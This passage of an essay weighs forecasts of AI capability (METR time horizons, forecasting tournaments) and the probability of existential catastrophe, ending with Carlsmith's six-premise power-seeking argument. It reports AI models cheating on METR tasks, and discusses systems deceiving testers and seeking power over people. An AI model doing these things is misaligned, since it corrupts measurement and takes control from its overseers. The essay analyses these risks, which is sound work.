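Both groups underestimated AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions, which may help explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

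Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is weaker evidence for extending trends than it seems, because many of the questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Such rules would be least reliable during the sort of abrupt change that people worried about AI expect.

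In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants' accuracy on questions resolved so far was unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk. Keeping only the most accurate participants' forecasts for 2100 therefore wouldn't tell us whether to raise or lower our estimate.

The experts, who thought extinction more likely, did better on the AI questions, which are arguably the only ones that should count. This is a reasonable but small point in their favour. All four results largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one observation than to four. They are also all about ability. Forecasting the olympiad medal doesn't show skill at predicting what a more powerful system will aim at, and much of the dispute about extinction concerns those aims.

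### How METR measures ability

Extending a trend requires a measure that stays comparable over time, and most AI tests don't provide one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master each new test so quickly that researchers have to replace it with a harder one, whose scores mean something different.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed using human time as the common unit. Their 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. (Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.)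 It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even.

For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The investor and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The odds of success therefore rise from even to four to one when the task is a quarter as long, so each halving of the length doubles them. On this curve, the model would have a 67% chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 33%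 chance of completing a 32-hour one.

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A system with that horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is in the same range, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the task, so METR compares them to the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not an experienced employee.

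### The ceiling, and what lies above it

The curve is only reliable if the tests include plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a human eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

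Cheating makes a model's abilities harder to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Harder tasks alone wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because when a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have completed the task without cheating.

These differences can determine whether a forecast looks good or bad. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative. An estimate of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would support her revised view, while an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model below the bottom of her original range, with half the year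 left.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so METR can measure ability on longer tasks partly because it relies more on guesses about how long people would take.

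The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

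The forecast depends more on the period used to estimate the growth rate than on errors in measuring today's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can do. METR's January figures give a doubling time for this horizon of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the best systems can now do 40-hour tasks, a working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, systems would reach that length in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. At the 196-day rate, it would take about three years. If today's horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR thinks, the earlier date would be only about four months later.

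Even a steady doubling time doesn't show that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1, released in December 2024, reached 40 minutes. Some of the progress between them may therefore have been easier than the chart suggests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has a scale like temperature's, on which equal steps represent equal gains. If so, scores can show which of two models is better, but not whether progress is speeding up.

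Forecasts based on trends can also underestimate progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes.

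### Dates and definitions

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, but forecasters are often predicting different things. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but forecasters differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify.

| Forecaster | Event | Median or typical date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
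| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI that automates coding | May 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| FRI superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and its two questions drew similar numbers of forecasters. Their answers differ by four years, probably mostly because the questions use different definitions. The harder one also requires physical skills, such as assembling a model car. FRI also set a demanding standard, asking its panel to imagine a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so a median of 2050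 implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year.

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, expected superintelligence to arrive 13 to 16 years earlier than FRI's panel expected AGI. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because a superintelligence would easily meet FRI's standard. The two groups must therefore disagree about the pace of progress.

The Project's dates have moved a lot. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI coding fully autonomously in 2027, although that year was a most likely guess and some of the team expected it later. After signs of a delay, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that national policy rested on a fantasy. The Japanese editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December model then moved the dates back by about four years, partly by including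 limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The Project has since moved its dates earlier again. A forecast that shifts by four years in eight months is very uncertain, and neither shift is good evidence that its critics or supporters were right.

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasts that extend past trends would underestimate progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a November 2026 METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much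 of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the study's most important findings, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

### Do benchmark gains measure power?

Skeptics reply that performance on these tests is a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the horizon covers only software. His objection to the success rate is strong when judging whether AI can replace an engineer, who has to be right nearly every time, but weaker when judging whether AI is dangerous. An attacker trying to break into a computer network needs to succeed only once, and can fail repeatedly as long as the failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed.

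Measured ability also depends on the kind of task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for its small, unrepresentative sample of people and its unrealistic tasks. Computers score the tasks, which involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few of them penalise mistakes. METR accepts much of this, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that AI performance drops substantially when results are judged as a whole by people rather than scored by a program.

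Naam tries to measure the difference. From data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Forecasters already expected a gap of up to tenfold because experts work much faster than the newcomers METR timed, but even a tenfold gap would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

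A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more mixed picture. Its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In October they also succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could manage at March's 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is fast progress, but it doesn't show whether progress on real work is keeping pace with METR's trend. Success rates also ranged by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

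Models seem particularly weak at judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to draw a useful trend line for judgment.

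An earlier METR experiment tested whether agents could improve on work that people had already refined. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since 2024. The best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed $2,500 for each 1%. More recent models might do better, but the result suggests that success on long coding tasks does not translate directly into faster research.

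Even a system that was excellent at research would not automatically have power over people. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian account of a Guardian article, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who thinks that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require far more practical skill in complex conditions, and that the world's inertia would slow any complete transformation. This is a good reason to lower the probability of a catastrophe in the next few years, but a weaker reason to lower the probability of one ever happening, because that depends on whether people would use the extra time to make the systems safer.

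## Probabilities for an event without precedent

A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do doesn't give the probability that they will cause an existential catastrophe, and Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for calculating that probability. For familiar dangers, people usually start with how often similar cases have turned out badly. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so anyone who wants a base rate has to take it from cases that resemble this one in some respect.

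### Which past cases?

The risk from AI can be described in several ways that could all be accurate but lead to very different base rates. AI is a powerful new technology, and people have introduced many of those without dying out. Advanced AI might also be to humans what humans were to the large mammals that disappeared after people reached their continents. And the claim that AI will kill everyone is a prediction of doom, and all such predictions have failed so far.

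Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to get a probability from a short record. It adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After n cases without an extinction, the rule therefore gives a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that the next case will cause one. The counts in the table are only illustrative, because there is no agreed list of cases for any of these classes.

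| Reference class | Assumed record | Suggested chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, per century | A species lasts a million years on average | 0.01% |
| Predictions of human extinction | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Powerful new technologies | 0 of 50 caused human extinction | 2% |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | 30 of 100 died out | 30% |

The highest figure is 3,000 times the lowest. Evidence about AI itself could in principle lead people with different starting estimates to agree, but it would have to be very strong. To move from 0.01% to 30%, someone would need evidence that is more than 4,000 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. FRI's skeptics and concerned participants drew on different parts of the past, which may explain much of the gap between them.

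It is also unclear what belongs in each class. The rule gives 8% if the list has ten powerful technologies instead of fifty, and 0.1% if it has a thousand. Every human species except our own has died out, but rats and pigeons have done well alongside a more intelligent species. To use the last row, we would have to decide whether humans facing AI would be more like Neanderthals or pigeons, which is most of what we are trying to find out.

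The record of failed predictions has the same problem. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad* (2025), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mentions earlier warnings that self-replicating nanotechnology would kill everyone, some of them from people who later warned about AI. His hosts reply that the same community was right to worry about pandemics before COVID-19. Thorstad doesn't count this as a success, because the community's distinctive warning was about pandemics that could end humanity. Predictions of safety can fail too. The blog post *Don’t Worry* discusses an article that, two years before the Manhattan Project began, told readers not to worry about nuclear chain reactions.

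### What survivors can't observe

Two rows of the table have a record of zero, and no other record was possible, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to add it to the list. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) describes this as an observation selection effect, in which observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show that the effect leads observers to underestimate the risk. For example, suppose a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and observers remain on only 50 of those planets and on all 500 of the others. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have a catastrophe in their past, so the observers would estimate a rate of about 9% when the true rate was 50%. If no observers remained on any planet the catastrophe struck, those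 on the other planets would estimate zero whatever the true rate was.

The effect can even distort the record from before humans existed. The asteroid that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs had to be about the right size for humans to evolve later. A much smaller one might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a much larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans as well.

However, the selection effect only weakens a reason for reassurance and provides no evidence that the risk is high. It also doesn't affect all of the evidence, since people can observe the extinction of other species and remember near misses with their own technology. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that avoids the bias, but this is little help with a technology that has only just appeared.

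### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They start from the premise that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because the risk of extinction is 10%, it must be able to explain the 10%. They think a forecaster can only convince a skeptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

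Narayanan and Kapoor reject induction because there is no suitable reference class, though they accept that suitability is a matter of degree. For a coin toss, past cases are an excellent guide, and for car accidents, different data might change the estimate by 20%. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 was harder, since a forecaster could have classed it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But they say we can learn nothing from past extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, because the fate of other species is at least some evidence that an advantage in intelligence can be dangerous, even if it doesn't give us a usable number.

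Scientists can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and scientists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the system.

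That leaves forecasters' judgment as the basis for an estimate. The middle half of the AI experts in the XPT gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the experts' written reasons contained speculation rather than quantitative models. A good record on other questions is a reason to trust a forecaster in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events.

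Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and each error worsens the score very little. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the average loss per question is of the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand, while luck changes scores by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

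These figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About a thousand would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. So a tendency to exaggerate the chances of rare events can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but only with far more questions about rare events than any tournament has asked. The test also wouldn't show whether a forecaster who was accurate about other rare events would be accurate about AI.

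Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. For example, people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to study it, and a very unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. If she gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 2.8%, although two of the four values are 0.1% or less. This objection to reporting the mean is weak, because the mean is also the correct figure for calculating her expected loss.

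They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense for a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development.

### What decisions imply

One reply is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against its launch in 1986. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but people still have to use them to make decisions.

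A simple calculation shows how a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. Count the loss from a catastrophe as $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output. The rule breaks even when

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion = $10 billion

which gives p = 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if no minister ever mentions a number. The decision implies only a limit, however, and the government might have other grounds for rejecting the rule, such as doubts about whether it would work.

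The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell similarly argues that refusing to assign a probability effectively gives the risk no weight. Aryeh Englander raised a related objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor also remark that a 15% estimate by Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic. This implies a threshold of about 0.015%, even though their essay argues against such exact figures.

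Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that their argument is about what a government can justify. A court may acquit someone who is probably guilty, because it requires a certain standard of proof before taking away a person's freedom. In the same way, a government might refuse to restrict AI even if it doesn't believe the risk is low. But the comparison is limited, because a wrongful acquittal rarely endangers everyone, and the usual reason for favouring the defendant is that a wrongful conviction would be worse.

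Even someone who accepts that decisions imply probabilities has to choose a starting probability. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) criticises people who defend extreme claims about the future by giving them "only" a 1% chance. There are countless such claims, and most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. Thorstad would give less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell replies that people reasonably disagree about which claims are initially implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default that everyone else must argue against. This seems right, but it means that the argument about decisions doesn't settle whether to start from 0.01% or 30%.

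Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what an estimate of AI risk assumes about people's efforts to prevent it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no similar baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't get this from a single P(doom).

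### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability is unsatisfactory partly because it combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, such as the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the die's faces. Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is epistemic.

The simplest remedy is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator might put a model's chance of producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. But a range is difficult to act on. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a regulator could use the upper end to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. If the range for existential risk is 0.1% to 20%, this choice could matter more than anything else in the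 analysis.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a more ambitious alternative. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and draws on a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. He imagines a die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You could then give three different answers about the next roll:

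- One face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Two faces in six definitely don't, so 4/6, or about 67%, could still have one.
- A third of the faces you have seen have a star, so you might estimate the chance of rolling one at 1/3.

The theory calls the 17% Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim. It calls the 67% Plausibility, which is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. The gap between them, three faces out of six, is ignorance. If you turned the die over and saw the other faces, the gap would close and both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

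For AI, Lohn would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the evidence on each side, ignoring I:

p = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons.

| [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
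|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row thinks she already has all the relevant evidence, and that three-quarters of it is against a catastrophe. More research wouldn't change her mind, so a policymaker who trusts her should decide now how much spending a 25% risk justifies. The expert in the bottom row has hardly any evidence either way and can't rule out a catastrophe. A policymaker who trusts him has much more reason to support research, and measures that keep options open until the results arrive.

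The method might also show where people disagree. FRI's skeptics and concerned participants gave probabilities that differed 250-fold at the start of their study, but Lohn points out that they could in theory have had equal Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics' numbers could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their disagreement would then be about the case against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this, since the groups found different arguments persuasive, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

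The 25% in the bottom row depends heavily on the formula, which leaves out the expert's ignorance. If we divided that ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, his probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The formula also produces odd results when there is no evidence on one side. For an expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999], who knows almost nothing, it gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. Asking people for Belief and Plausibility directly is therefore safer than deriving them from a P(doom).

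Combining several experts' views requires further choices. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. If they are evidence against it, the experts partly contradict each other, and the amount of conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

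| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Belief varies by a factor of ten even though the experts said the same thing each time. Both rules also assume that the experts provide independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn recommends a form of averaging for those cases.

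Dempster's rule can also give absurd results, as *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) warns. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%.

Lohn acknowledges the paradoxes and accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Forecasters have also had much less practice with them than with probability. He proposes that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This modest, practical step is probably worth adopting even without the mathematics. It would let a candid expert admit to having little evidence, but it would not provide more evidence.

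### Worry about what nobody can analyse

If ignorance makes a danger hard to rule out, people may worry most about the dangers they understand least. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested that this happens in the study of existential risk. When people first hear of a possible threat, they might reasonably give it a probability of around 10%. Analysis usually lowers this estimate, but the estimate changes little when the threat is very hard to analyse.

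Such an estimate can still be coherent. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10%. She thinks that if she understood it clearly, there would be a 90% chance of her estimate falling to 1% and a 10% chance of it rising to 91%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 0.9% + 9.1% = 10%

She expects to find that she worried too much, but it would be a mistake to lower her estimate in advance, because more than nine of its ten percentage points come from the unlikely case in which the risk looks much higher once she understands it better.

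Toby Ord's ranking in his book *The Precipice* fits Garfinkel's claim about which risks people worry about most. Misaligned AI comes first. Engineered pandemics tie for second with unforeseen dangers from human activity, which are probably the hardest risks to analyse. Nuclear war and climate change rank lower. However, this is one person's list, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

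Other cases fit this pattern less well. An alien invasion is very hard to analyse, but hardly anyone worries about it, so difficulty seems to sustain worry only when people already had some reason to worry. Clarity can also raise concern, as it did when physicists learned that nuclear chain reactions were possible. Some apparent clarity may also be false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a very low estimate is suspect if the chance of an error in the argument behind it is much higher than the estimate itself. The pattern is probably real, but the 90% chance that clarity would be reassuring is a guess.

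Thorstad calls the same pattern "regression to the inscrutable" and considers it a mistake. In his view, people proposed a series of ways humanity might end, found most implausible on inspection, and moved their confidence to the ones they couldn't inspect. Pierson and Gibert suggested to him that this could be reasonable, since any remaining risk must lie where it is hard to rule out. Thorstad agreed that if the total risk this century is high, it must come from sources like AI. But he sees no independent evidence that the total is high, and without it, each danger that turns out to be small is a reason to lower the estimates for the others.

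Gibert compared this to checking a book for errors. If an author knows that one of fifty sentences is false and finds that the first forty-nine are true, the last must be false. If she has no particular reason to expect an error, forty-nine true sentences should make her more confident in the fiftieth.

A calculation illustrates how far past false alarms should lower the estimate for AI. Thorstad lists five dangers that he thinks are now unlikely to end humanity: earthquakes, supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. Suppose people had initially given each a 10% chance of doing so. If one such worry in ten is justified, the chance of five false alarms in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If people who worry about extinction are alarmists and the risk is always 1%, five false alarms are certain. Someone who initially thought these hypotheses equally likely would have given the next danger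 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%. After the false alarms, her probability for the first hypothesis should be 0.59 ÷ 1.59, or 37%. Her estimate for the next danger should therefore fall to 0.37 × 10% + 0.63 × 1%, or about 4.3%.

Thorstad is right that false alarms should lower the estimate, but on these assumptions five of them lower it by only about a fifth. He has said that his own estimate of total existential risk would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, and the false alarms alone can't justify that. He would also need to start from a low estimate, based for example on the long survival of most species. The calculation probably overstates the effect of the false alarms, because few people ever gave earthquakes a 10% chance of ending humanity.

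Another reply to Thorstad is that the risks hardest to analyse may also be the largest. Scientists can study natural dangers partly because these dangers have a long history, which also limits how large the risk can be. If a natural danger had a 10% chance of wiping out a species every century, only about one species in 38,000 would last 10,000 years, and many have lasted for millions. A new technology has no such history, so nobody can use the past to measure its risk or show that the risk is small. A system that could outthink the people trying to control it would also be both harder to predict and more dangerous.

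This reply shows that a risk nobody can analyse could be large, but not that AI is such a risk. The history of natural dangers doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out Thorstad's eternity of Christmas carols either. To take AI more seriously than the carols, people need arguments about how it would cause a catastrophe, or evidence from AI systems themselves.

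## Long arguments that cannot be tested as a whole

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to spell out, step by step, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the claim that this will happen by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

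| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
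| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one in which someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make a system that never sought power, but perhaps not so hard to make one that behaved well in the situations it would meet. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceived its testers. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the defeat of humanity. Someone who found these considerations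 a little less reassuring might put both premises at 60%. If the other four premises stayed the same, the total would then be about 12%, more than twice Carlsmith's figure.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can produce a rise of about that size. Moving premises 1 and 4 to 74%, premise 2 to 91%, and premises 3 and 5 to 46% would give a total of 10%, without changing any premise by more than 11 points. Few people could explain why they believe 46% and not 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

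### Testing the parts

Researchers can investigate some parts of the argument separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. These claims are close but not identical to his premises, so evidence for them doesn't translate exactly into a probability for his argument.

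The later premises are much harder to test because they are conditional. The 40% for premise 5 applies to a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. This has never happened, so there are no cases from which to count how often people regain control.

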